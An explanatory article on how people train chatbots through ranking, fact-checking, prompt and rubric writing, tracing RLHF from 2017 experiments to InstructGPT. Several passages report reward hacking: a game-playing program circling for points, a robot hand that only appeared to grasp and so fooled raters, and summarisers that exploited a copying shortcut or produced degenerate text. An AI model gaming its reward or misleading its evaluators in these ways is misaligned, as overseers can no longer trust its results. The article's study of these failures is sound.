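# Human feedback tasks in chatbot training: ranking responses, checking facts, writing prompts and writing rubrics

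## The tasks people do in chatbot training, and where their judgments go

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model, a program that produces text one word or word fragment at a time. It has been trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of that further training depends on people, who rank the model's responses, check the facts in them, and write prompts (the messages a user gives the model), sample dialogues, and rubrics (lists of criteria for judging a response). People paid to do this are data workers, whatever their contract. Many of them work through vendors, companies that recruit data workers and sell their work to AI developers.

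### From predicting text to answering questions

Training starts with the model guessing the next word in passages from a very large body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first the model's guesses are close to random. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model a little at a time, and after millions of sentences "right", "around" and "back" become likely guesses.

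A model at this stage continues text, and an answer is only one possible continuation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only the word-guessing stage, names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had the later training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

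That later training begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write demonstrations, which are responses for the model to imitate, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them word by word. This teaches the model the form of an answer, but not which of two passable answers is better or what to avoid. Preference training supplies that information. A rater, meaning a data worker who judges responses, reads two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the best one. Each pick is a comparison. Thousands of comparisons are used to train a separate model, the reward model, to give higher scores to responses that raters would probably approve of. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot then produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The reward can also come from other sources, such as a rubric or an automatic check of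 a maths answer. Some later methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI combined these steps to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a team of 40 contractors. The training data included demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings of responses to about 33,000. Reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts, and nobody wrote or ranked responses for that step because the reward model scored them instead. Raters' judgments therefore affect responses they never read, through the model's predictions of what they would have preferred. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these preferences are mostly those of the contractors and the researchers, which are much narrower than "human values".

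### One tenant's question in five tasks

The five tasks enter this process at different points.

| Task | What the worker sees | What the worker submits | Which training step uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses | A prompt and two or more responses | An order of preference, often with a written reason | Preference training |
| Checking facts | A response, plus whatever sources the worker can find | A verdict on each claim, with corrections | Supervised fine-tuning (the corrected response) or preference training (the faulty one as the loser) |
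| Writing prompts | A topic or a type of request | A prompt, sometimes with explicit requirements | All of them |
| Writing dialogues | A scenario, or a live model | Several turns of conversation | Supervised fine-tuning if the worker writes the replies, preference training if the worker chooses between the model's replies |
| Writing rubrics | A prompt, often with an ideal response | A list of weighted criteria | Reinforcement learning |

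In an invented prompt, a tenant in the United States writes, "I moved out five weeks ago and my landlord is keeping my whole $1,200 deposit because of wear on the carpet. What can I do?" The model produces two responses.

> Response A: I'm sorry, that's a stressful situation. US landlords must return a deposit within 30 days, so yours has already broken the law. You can write and ask for the full $1,200, and mention small claims court if you hear nothing back.

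> Response B: The deadline for returning a deposit depends on your state. Which state do you live in? Meanwhile, you can ask the landlord in writing for an itemized list of deductions. Landlords can usually charge for damage but not for ordinary wear. It would help to keep any photos from the day you moved out.

A rater puts B first and gives a reason: "A is friendlier and has a clearer plan. But I doubt there is one deadline for the whole country, and a tenant who quotes it in a letter could look foolish. B is dry and doesn't tell the tenant what to do if the landlord refuses, but nothing in it misleads." A conventional reward model learns only from the order, B over A. Some methods train on written feedback, though Lambert counts them among the less explored. Lambert also points out that the winning response only has to be better than the others on the screen, even if it is wrong, so a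 rater who compares two wrong answers still produces usable data.

Real ranking jobs can involve more reading than this. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who read actual ChatGPT users' prompts, sometimes along with a summary of the same user's earlier requests. The contractors first write down what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of responses.

The rater above only doubted the 30-day deadline, but a fact-checker looks it up. State laws set different deadlines for deposits, so the claim is false, and the statement that the landlord has already broken the law therefore has no basis. The checker marks both and supplies a correction. The corrected text can serve as a demonstration, and the original can become the rejected response in a comparison. Lambert describes the same construction for mathematics, with a correct answer preferred over an incorrect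 one. Fact-checking is often one part of a ranking job. Where it needs special knowledge, vendors look for specialists. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* uses the phrase "expert fact-checking" for the work of doctors and lawyers who label medical and legal material. The tenant example suggests why specialists are needed, since a rater with no legal training could easily miss the false deadline in the warmer and more confident of the two responses.

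Someone also has to supply the prompts, such as the tenant's question. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from people trying earlier versions of the model. To train the first version, however, they had to ask contractors to write some, since users seldom sent plain instructions to the older GPT-3. The contractors invented tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts for uses described by people on OpenAI's waiting list. Prompt writing has outlasted much of the other manual work. Lambert names it as one of the main remaining uses of human data, because the prompts determine which topics the model trains on.

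A constrained prompt sets explicit requirements for the response. The tenant's prompt might be: "Write a letter to my landlord asking for my $1,200 deposit back. Keep it under 120 words, ask for an itemized list of deductions, and don't mention court." Two raters may still disagree about the letter's tone, but they are unlikely to disagree about whether it is under 120 words.

Few tenants give all the relevant facts in one message, which is a reason to train on dialogues as well. A worker who writes a dialogue may play both parts. The worker opens as the tenant with "My landlord kept my deposit. Is that legal?" and replies as the assistant, "It can be, if the money covers damage and not ordinary wear. Which state are you in, and did you get a list of deductions?" The tenant answers, "Ohio. No list, just a text about the carpet." The assistant's last turn is "Then start by asking for that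 list in writing. I can draft the letter if you tell me when you moved out." The assistant's turns are demonstrations of asking questions before giving advice.

In another form of the task, the worker writes only the user's messages. Lambert reproduces an early screen from Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, on which the worker chats with the model and chooses between two candidate replies. In jobs of this kind, the conversation usually continues from the chosen reply, producing a series of comparisons. This costs the developer more because the model has to stay online while people work. But according to micro1's *Types of pipelines*, a vendor's guide for customers, it also lets workers deliberately test for failures, for example by trying to get a shop's chatbot to do maths problems.

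A rubric for the tenant's original question could have these four lines:

- Critical (weight 5): the response makes clear that the deadline depends on the state, or asks where the tenant lives.
- Important (weight 3): it advises the tenant to ask in writing for an itemized list of deductions.
- Optional (weight 1): it mentions small claims court as a later step.
- Pitfall (weight −2): it declares that the landlord has broken the law without knowing the state.

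The four labels come from *UpBench* (2025), a test of AI systems on freelance jobs for which experts wrote between 5 and 20 criteria per job. In training, an AI model called a judge model decides which criteria a response meets, and the result becomes the reward. Response B meets the critical and important criteria. Response A meets only the optional one and makes the mistake listed as a pitfall. The rubric and the rater agree here, but the rubric's author had to decide what mattered before seeing any new response, while the rater could react to anything in the responses themselves.

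Writing a rubric is slow. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a worker under the pseudonym Katya described a project at the vendor Mercor. Several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, then an ideal response to each, then a detailed list of what made it ideal. One set took hours. People write rubrics for subjects such as financial analysis and advertising copy, where no program can test an answer the way it can test whether code runs. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preferences and rubrics are now the two dominant forms of supervision for such subjects.

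### Instructions, and the people who enforce them

Raters judge responses against set criteria, not just by their own taste. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) are a template that customers can adapt. Under this template, the worker first writes a clear, open-ended prompt on an assigned topic, including any context the model needs and avoiding yes/no questions. The worker then ranks the model's outputs by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order", and explains the ranking, including any trade-off between the three.

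The definitions are short. Helpfulness means that the output follows the instructions and helps solve the task. Accuracy means that the information is correct, does not mislead and leaves out nothing relevant. Harmlessness covers physical, mental and social harm. These definitions do not settle the tenant's case. One rater could argue that response A wins on helpfulness, the top priority, because it contains a full plan. Another could answer that a plan with a false deadline does not help solve the task. Both would be following the guidelines, and only the written explanation would show where they disagreed. Lambert says that commercial projects use much longer documents, full of corner cases. Some of the vagueness remains, though. A guide from the OpenAI project that Cox describes asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

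Four parties handle the work. The developer decides what the model should improve at, agrees on the instructions with the vendor and trains the model on the resulting data. The vendor recruits workers and delivers the data. According to Lambert, it usually does so in weekly batches over a period such as six weeks, with the first weeks spent mostly on calibration. The worker does the task, sometimes without knowing who it is for. Katya's managers, for example, spoke only of "the client". A reviewer, often another contractor, checks what the worker submitted.

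*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes a large-scale example of this chain, with OpenAI as the developer and Mercor as one of the vendors. Some projects had more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. Part of the reviewers' job was to catch workers who had used a chatbot to do the task. Their instructions ruled out AI-detection software as unreliable, so they had to look for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously quick work.

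### Why this is not the same as drawing boxes

Reviewers can measure accuracy in older kinds of data work in a way they can't for a rater's preference between two chatbot responses. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2024), in *A typology of artificial intelligence data work*, observed workers in Kenya and Uganda who labelled images and video for the outsourcing company Sama. The workers drew rectangles around objects, traced outlines and marked points on faces and hands. Every project had to reach at least 95% accuracy, and some self-driving car clients demanded 98 or 99%. A supervisor could check whether each object in a street scene had the right label.

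Typologies of data work classify the chatbot tasks differently. Muldoon and colleagues describe a pipeline in which people collect, select and annotate data, others check its quality, engineers train the model, and data workers return at the end to evaluate it. They add that the scheme comes from computer vision and would probably look different for language. It does look different for chatbots, because comparisons and rubrics supply the reward during training itself. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, has categories that fit the chatbot tasks better. Its six job functions include "data annotation", which covers labelling and sorting; "model training", which covers demonstrations and feedback on responses; and "model evaluation", which covers accuracy checks and prompts designed to provoke bad output.

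Privacy International instead distinguishes workers by how much they need to know. It says generic labellers and subject experts do technically the same type of work, labelling images or text. This is partly right, because even simple labelling takes judgment. In one of its examples, a labeller has to decide whether a shirt's reflection in a mirror counts as a shirt. But the client can settle that question once, with a rule that covers every later reflection. No such rule settles how much a friendly tone should count in a reply to a worried tenant. Chatbot workers also sometimes have to write the reply themselves, which is not part of the job for workers who draw boxes on images.

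## 2017 to 2020: choosing between two outputs

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for each attempt the model makes, and nobody can write a formula to score a reply to a worried tenant. Before ChatGPT existed, researchers who trained simulated robots and game-playing programs had the same problem. They showed a person two attempts and asked which was better.

### Formulas, scores and comparisons

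A programmer who writes a reward by hand has to guess which measurable quantities add up to the intended result. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a wrong guess in the boat-racing game Coast Runners, where the reward included points for hitting green blocks along the course. According to DeepMind (2020), the program steering the boat kept circling to hit the same blocks and never completed the race. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises without any improvement in what the designers wanted.

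Even a formula that works can be awkward to write. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a formula for making a simulated robot do backflips. It multiplies the robot's backward roll by a sum of terms for its height, the work done by its joints and its backward slide, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The researchers spent two hours on it. Human judgments, which took less than an hour of a person's time, produced a flip they thought was more elegant.

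Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that demonstrating the behaviour instead is hard when the robot has many joints and a body nothing like a human one. A person who can't demonstrate a backflip on such a robot can still recognise a good one. So the remaining option is to have people judge the model's own attempts, and the question is what form those judgments should take.

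*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that the researchers tried having raters score responses from 1 to 10 early on, but gave it up. A score in principle holds more information than a choice between two responses, but good raters often used the scale differently, so the researchers had to convert one person's scores into another's. If most scores were 7 or 8, a careless rater could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training because raters adjusted to the changing model's output. Comparisons avoid the problem of scale, since a harsh rater and a generous one can still agree on which response is better.

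Christiano and colleagues likewise found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. They also ran tests with simulated, error-free judgments. In these tests, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from exact scores on robotics tasks, where the size of the reward varied a lot, but neither format was consistently better on Atari games.

### Robots and Atari games

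Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", and took three to five seconds per pair. The researchers told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and added a line or two on what counted as better in each task. For a four-legged robot, standing upright came first and speed to the right was the tiebreaker. Before judging an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes.

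The program accumulated hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for anyone to watch. The contractors judged less than 1% of it, and a reward model supplied the reward for the rest. Meanwhile, the policy (the model in training, viewed as a rule for choosing actions) kept producing new clips for the contractors to compare.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons per task brought the policy close to the performance of one with access to the true reward. Human choices ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as error-free simulated ones, depending on the task. Results were mixed on the seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, possibly because such short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a standard program with access to the game's score. An untrained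 program rarely overtakes a car by accident, so it learns little from the score, whereas the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each of these human-feedback results comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks don't mean much.

The backflip took about 900 comparisons, which the researchers judged themselves. This result is more informative because no existing reward function described the behaviour. The method was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

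Two early failures showed problems that later recurred with language models. In the first, the researchers collected comparisons for the game Pong only at the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that the policy had reached situations on which nobody had given feedback, and the reward model overestimated their reward. In the second, OpenAI reports that a robot hand trained to grasp an object instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. More comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the raters were fooled. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

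### From a pick to a number

A pick shows only which of two responses won, but reinforcement learning needs a separate reward for each response. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model for paired comparisons, connects the two. It assumes that each item has a positive strength, and that its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A response's strength is e^r, where r is its reward, so the strength stays positive even when the reward is negative.

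Suppose that a reward model gives the tenant's Response B a reward of 1.2 and Response A a reward of 0.4. The strengths are e^1.2 = 3.32 and e^0.4 = 1.49, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers B is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) = 0.69. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by B's strength gives the usual form:

> P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

The right-hand side applies the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, to the difference in rewards. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, the difference of 0.8 in the example gives 0.69, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

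Training needs a measure of how wrong the prediction was. This measure, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the rater actually chose:

> loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

If the rater picks B, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the rater picks A, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is 1.17. Training changes the numbers inside the reward model to lower the average loss, which is the same as making the observed choices as probable as possible. A surprising choice has more effect than an expected one, because the push on the gap between the two rewards equals the probability the model gave to the output the rater rejected. That push is 0.31 towards a wider gap if the rater picked B, and 0.69 towards a narrower one if the rater picked A.

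Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win but the level of the scale is arbitrary. The size of the gap between rewards reflects how reliably people would choose one response over the other, not necessarily how much better it is. If nearly every rater would prefer a letter without a typo to the same letter with one, the reward model should learn a large gap, even though the improvement is tiny.

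Raters sometimes click the wrong button, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, so the predicted probability that a rater would choose a given clip could not exceed 0.95. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded "can't tell" answers.

A reward model for text is usually a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The formula also works for more than two texts. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to pick the best of four, and calculated each text's probability of winning as its strength divided by the sum of all four strengths. OpenAI's raters later ranked four to nine responses at a time.

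### Keeping the model near its starting point

The obvious next step would be to train the policy to get the highest possible reward. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted something first:

> R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces that response, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model produces it. The logarithm is zero if the two probabilities are equal and grows as the policy becomes more likely than the starting model to produce the response. β sets how much this change lowers the reward. If the policy has become 20 times as likely to produce Response B, the logarithm is 3.0. With β at 0.1, B's reward falls from 1.2 to 0.9. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is called the KL divergence, and it measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model.

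The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give the tenant either response. With β at 1, the best policy gives B 2.2 times as often as A, which matches the odds that a rater prefers B. With β at 0.1, it gives B about 3,000 times as often, so a small β turns a modest preference into near-certainty. Later methods that train on pairs without a reward model start from the same formula.

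Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model without the penalty. The model continued passages from books, and its reward came from a program that recognised positive product reviews. It continued every passage with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the program rated 99.97% positive. An extra reward for varied output did not help. The penalty works because the starting model would almost never produce such a string, so a model that produces it often loses a lot of reward. The penalty also keeps the model's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, and makes the model less likely to give the same answer every time.

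The penalty keeps text fluent, but it can't correct a wrong reward. During one run, a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model still produced natural language but was trained towards the content raters would score lowest. The instructions had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and soon the model produced only such text, even when continuing an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop a run, as a worker on a Toyota assembly line can by pulling a cord.

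### How a summariser learned to copy

The move from games to language took about two years. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that a mid-2017 prototype using an older type of language model did not look promising enough to scale up. A larger team started in 2018, and Ziegler and colleagues reported its first results. They used GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, and hired raters through the vendor Scale AI.

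Two of the four tasks were about style. Raters read a passage from a book and four possible continuations, then picked the most positive or the most vividly descriptive, depending on the task. Offering four at once meant that they had to read the passage only once. Raters preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original 88% of the time for positivity and 86% for description. Increasing the number of choices to 20,000 gave no clear improvement.

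The other two tasks, summarizing news articles and summarizing posts on the discussion site Reddit, took 60,000 choices. Summaries were harder to judge because raters had to weigh different kinds of faults against each other, such as a missing main point and a wrong name.

Agreement was low on both kinds of task. According to the paper's main text, the authors chose the same option as the hired raters 38% of the time on positive style and 46% on Reddit summaries, where chance would give 25%. Two authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time, so even people who had designed the task often differed. But a table in the appendix gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between pairs of raters, and lists agreement between an author and a rater as 44% on positive style and 38% on summaries. In both versions, the hired raters agreed with the authors more often than chance but less than half the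 time.

Raters preferred the trained summariser's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. The researchers then counted how many of its sentences did not appear in the source, and checked 30 summaries of each type for accuracy.

| Model | New sentences, Reddit | New sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no further training | 96.3% | 91.7% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
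| Trained on human-written summaries | 96.9% | 83.6% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on raters' choices | 29.0% | 2.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Trained on both | 94.0% | 69.6% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The model had learned to copy whole sentences, and it did so with some skill. For instance, it copied the opening words of 28.3% of Reddit posts, but of only 0.2% of posts that began with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, though, so this skill may not have come from training on the raters' choices.

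Part of the explanation is that the instructions required raters to reject summaries containing information missing from the source but did not mention copying. GPT-2's own sentences were usually false, while those it happened to copy were usually true, so raters who followed the instructions rewarded copying. This explains why the copying model beat other models, but not why raters preferred it to the human-written summaries, which OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes as accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Raters also preferred the first three sentences of the source, copied without a model, to the human-written summaries.

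The researchers concluded that many raters had been using a shortcut, which OpenAI describes as "if the summary copies, then select it". Raters can check whether a sentence appears in the source much faster than they can read an article and decide whether a paraphrase is fair. The researchers inferred this from the results and did not observe raters at work, so it isn't certain how many used the shortcut. The conditions made it likely, because the model was learning while the raters worked and their answers had to come back within about 30 minutes. This left little time for quality control, and the team often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run was over.

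The agreement figures in the appendix fit this account. On positive style, raters agreed with an author slightly more often than with one another (44% against 38%). On summaries, they agreed more with one another (46%) than with an author (38%). A shortcut common among raters but not among authors would produce that result on summaries, though the margins of error are wide, so this is only a hint. It also suggests that agreement between raters is a poor test for shortcuts, because two people who use the same shortcut will agree.

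The reward model learns only from the rater's choice, so it can't distinguish a rater who read the article from one who searched it for a matching sentence. This shortcut did little harm on GPT-2's original output, where copied sentences were the accurate ones. It became harmful when training produced more and more of whatever the shortcut favoured. The problem could not be detected from the 96% score, because raters from the same pool supplied both the training data and the final test. As one remedy, Ziegler and colleagues proposed asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it, since two people who disagree about the worst fault may still accept that each has found a real one.

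### A second attempt, with closer supervision

The next year, several of the same researchers tried summaries again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They used larger models and collected 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries of a Reddit post. Raters no longer had to answer immediately. The team gave them a large batch, retrained the models on everything collected so far, and then sent out a new batch.

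The biggest change was in how the team treated the raters. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged. Hourly pay removed the direct financial reason to hurry, although new raters still had to reach a minimum speed and a minimum level of agreement with the researchers. During their paid training, raters judged some comparisons and immediately saw what the researchers had chosen and why. Later they could ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours or discuss disagreements on a video call. The team dismissed the worst performers.

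The task also made it harder for raters to take shortcuts. Before seeing the post, they read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. They then compared the summaries, using a nine-point scale to rate how confident they were that one was better. The reward model's loss used only which summary they preferred, not how confident they were.

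On a subset of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Chance agreement is 50% with two options, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the gap between raters and researchers had closed. Across the whole training set, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. Where there were enough overlapping judgments to test it, taking the majority verdict of three raters raised agreement from 72% to 77%. The team still collected only one judgment for most pairs, because it preferred covering more pairs to getting more reliable judgments. Leaving out the least confident judgments or the weakest raters did not improve the reward model. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but the copying shortcut had pushed every comparison in the same direction.

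Much of the remaining disagreement came from the task itself. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries about crying in front of her future mother-in-law while shopping for a wedding dress. She is also having trouble organising her bridesmaids. Raters compared two summaries of the post. The first covers both problems but wrongly says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. The second contains no errors but mentions only her fear of crying and causing offence. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. The researchers picked this example because it was hard, and training raters could not give it a correct answer.

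A small group set the standard for a good summary, as later happened with InstructGPT. Stiennon and colleagues aimed for summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they trained raters to judge summaries the same way. They consider this reasonable for summaries. When people disagree about what a model should do, however, they write that researchers' opinions are probably the wrong standard and that people affected by the technology should help set it.

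Raters preferred the summaries of a model trained on comparisons, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons did better still. Its summaries tended to be longer than the human ones, which raters liked, but after a statistical correction for length, raters still preferred them about 65% of the time. The model also summarised news articles well without any training on news.

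"Better than human" here means better than the short summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts, often carelessly. The experiment also does not settle whether comparisons are a better use of raters' time than demonstrations. The team had paid for thousands of hours of comparisons and could not afford an equal amount of carefully written summaries to train a rival model, so the model that scored 43% had learned by imitating the Reddit summaries instead.

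The reward model had learned more than a surface pattern. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, so that it attributed an action to the wrong person, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But the reward model was biased toward longer summaries. Raters had edited some summaries to improve them, and when the edits made a summary shorter, other raters preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the reward model favored it only 63% of the time. Later studies of rater bias found several such preferences, including one for length.

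To find out how far they could trust the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it, each with a different penalty strength β, and had raters compare the results with the human-written summaries. With a strong penalty, the policies improved. With weaker penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising, but raters liked the summaries less. Eventually the scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

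The most extreme policy produced summaries that were nearly all alike. One post was about a landlord who had not repaired a fridge that had been broken for a month. Its summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends with "pls halp". The summary of a post about wanting to learn gymnastics also contains "stubbornly postponees", three question marks and a similar plea. Both summaries still give a rough idea of the post. The policy's KL divergence from its starting model was about 250, compared with 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter summariser.

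## 2021 and 2022: writing prompts, model answers and both sides of a dialogue

People who helped train the summarisation models only had to judge summaries, because Reddit supplied the posts and a first set of summaries. There was no similar source of instructions and responses for a general assistant. GPT-3's users seldom typed instructions. Someone who wanted a story about a frog, for example, might type the opening sentence and let the model continue. Contractors therefore had to write the first instructions, along with good responses to them.

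Researchers had already built large collections of instructions, such as FLAN and T0, out of public datasets for language software. Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, another on about a million from T0, and a third on only about 13,000 of OpenAI's own demonstrations. Raters preferred the FLAN copy to the third just 30% of the time, and the T0 copy to the third just 27%. Public datasets tend to contain tasks that a program can mark, such as sorting texts into categories or answering questions. These two kinds of task made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

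### Forty contractors and three kinds of prompt

OpenAI found its contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, and chose them with a four-part screening test. Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings and ranked model responses, and OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers on both tasks. Candidates also wrote responses to a few delicate prompts, which researchers graded from 1 to 7, with 6 as a soft cutoff. Finally, they listed the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could recognise it for many groups, but it could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

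Such a test favours candidates who already judge the way the researchers do, but it seems to have affected agreement less than one might expect. The contractors agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and a second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the test, agreed on 77%.

The contractors wrote three kinds of prompt:

- A plain prompt is any task the contractor can think of, for example "Write a story about a wise frog". OpenAI asked only that the tasks vary.
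- A few-shot prompt is an instruction with several worked examples. The instruction might be "Give the sentiment for a tweet", followed by tweets marked positive or negative. OpenAI turned each set into several training prompts. From five tweets it made five prompts, each with a different tweet left to answer and the other four as examples.
- A user-based prompt fits a use that somebody had described when applying for access to GPT-3. If an applicant planned an advice service for tenants (an invented case), a contractor might write, "Answer this tenant's email in plain English and list the documents they should collect."

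After OpenAI trained a first model on this material, people began sending it real instructions through a test page called the Playground, where OpenAI notified them that it could train on what they typed. OpenAI removed near-duplicates and personal information, and kept at most 200 prompts per user. It then relied less on the contractors' own prompts at each successive stage of training.

| Training step | Prompts | From contractors | From users | What contractors added |
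|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | One demonstration per prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Contractors wrote less than the figure of 13,000 demonstrations suggests, because each few-shot set counts several times and many of the answers were as short as "positive". Demonstrations for contractors' own prompts had a median length of 18 tokens (words or word fragments), which is about one sentence. For users' prompts, the median was 39 tokens.

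Contractors who answered a user's prompt had to guess what the user wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. They couldn't see where the prompt came from or what the user planned to do with the response.

### Ranking up to nine responses at once

Reading a prompt takes time, so OpenAI had contractors rank four to nine responses to each one. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36.

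These comparisons overlap a great deal, because a contractor who ranks the first response above the second and the second above the third has also ranked the first above the third. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and about 18 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one order. So a ranking of nine contains about half as much information as 36 independent comparisons.

The overlap caused trouble when OpenAI shuffled the comparisons from all prompts together and trained the reward model on them one by one. Each response from a nine-way ranking came up eight times in a single pass through the data. The reward model overfitted, meaning it learned those particular responses too closely and became worse at judging new ones. OpenAI fixed this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single training example. For a nine-way ranking, the reward model scored each response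 once and was adjusted once, using the average of the usual loss over all 36 pairs. Because of the averaging, a prompt with 36 comparisons counted no more than a prompt with 6. The new method also required less computation, and the reward model became much better at predicting rankings it had not seen.

When a contractor ranks many responses at once, a single mistake can produce several wrong comparisons. Suppose response A to the tenant, with its false 30-day deadline, is the worst of nine. A contractor who misses the error and ranks A first gets eight comparisons wrong, all in A's favour. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor rank the responses to each prompt, so no other ranking would offset the mistake.

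### What raters answered besides the ranking

When raters evaluated the models, they also scored each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it. Some asked whether the response failed to follow the instruction, satisfied a constraint the user had set, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Others asked about made-up information, sexual or violent content, harmful advice and moral judgments. These answers were used only for evaluation, since the reward model was trained on the rankings alone.

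OpenAI had earlier asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because they had to speculate about how somebody would use the text. The narrower questions were easier to answer, but most of the problems they covered were too rare to show a reliable difference between models. Made-up information was common enough to show one. On tasks where the response should draw only on the prompt, such as summaries, GPT-3 invented something 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%.

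OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluation. In the evaluation, a much more helpful response could still rank higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, except on high-stakes subjects. The instructions named legal advice as one of these subjects, so under the evaluation rules the false deadline in response A to the tenant should have outweighed its complete plan.

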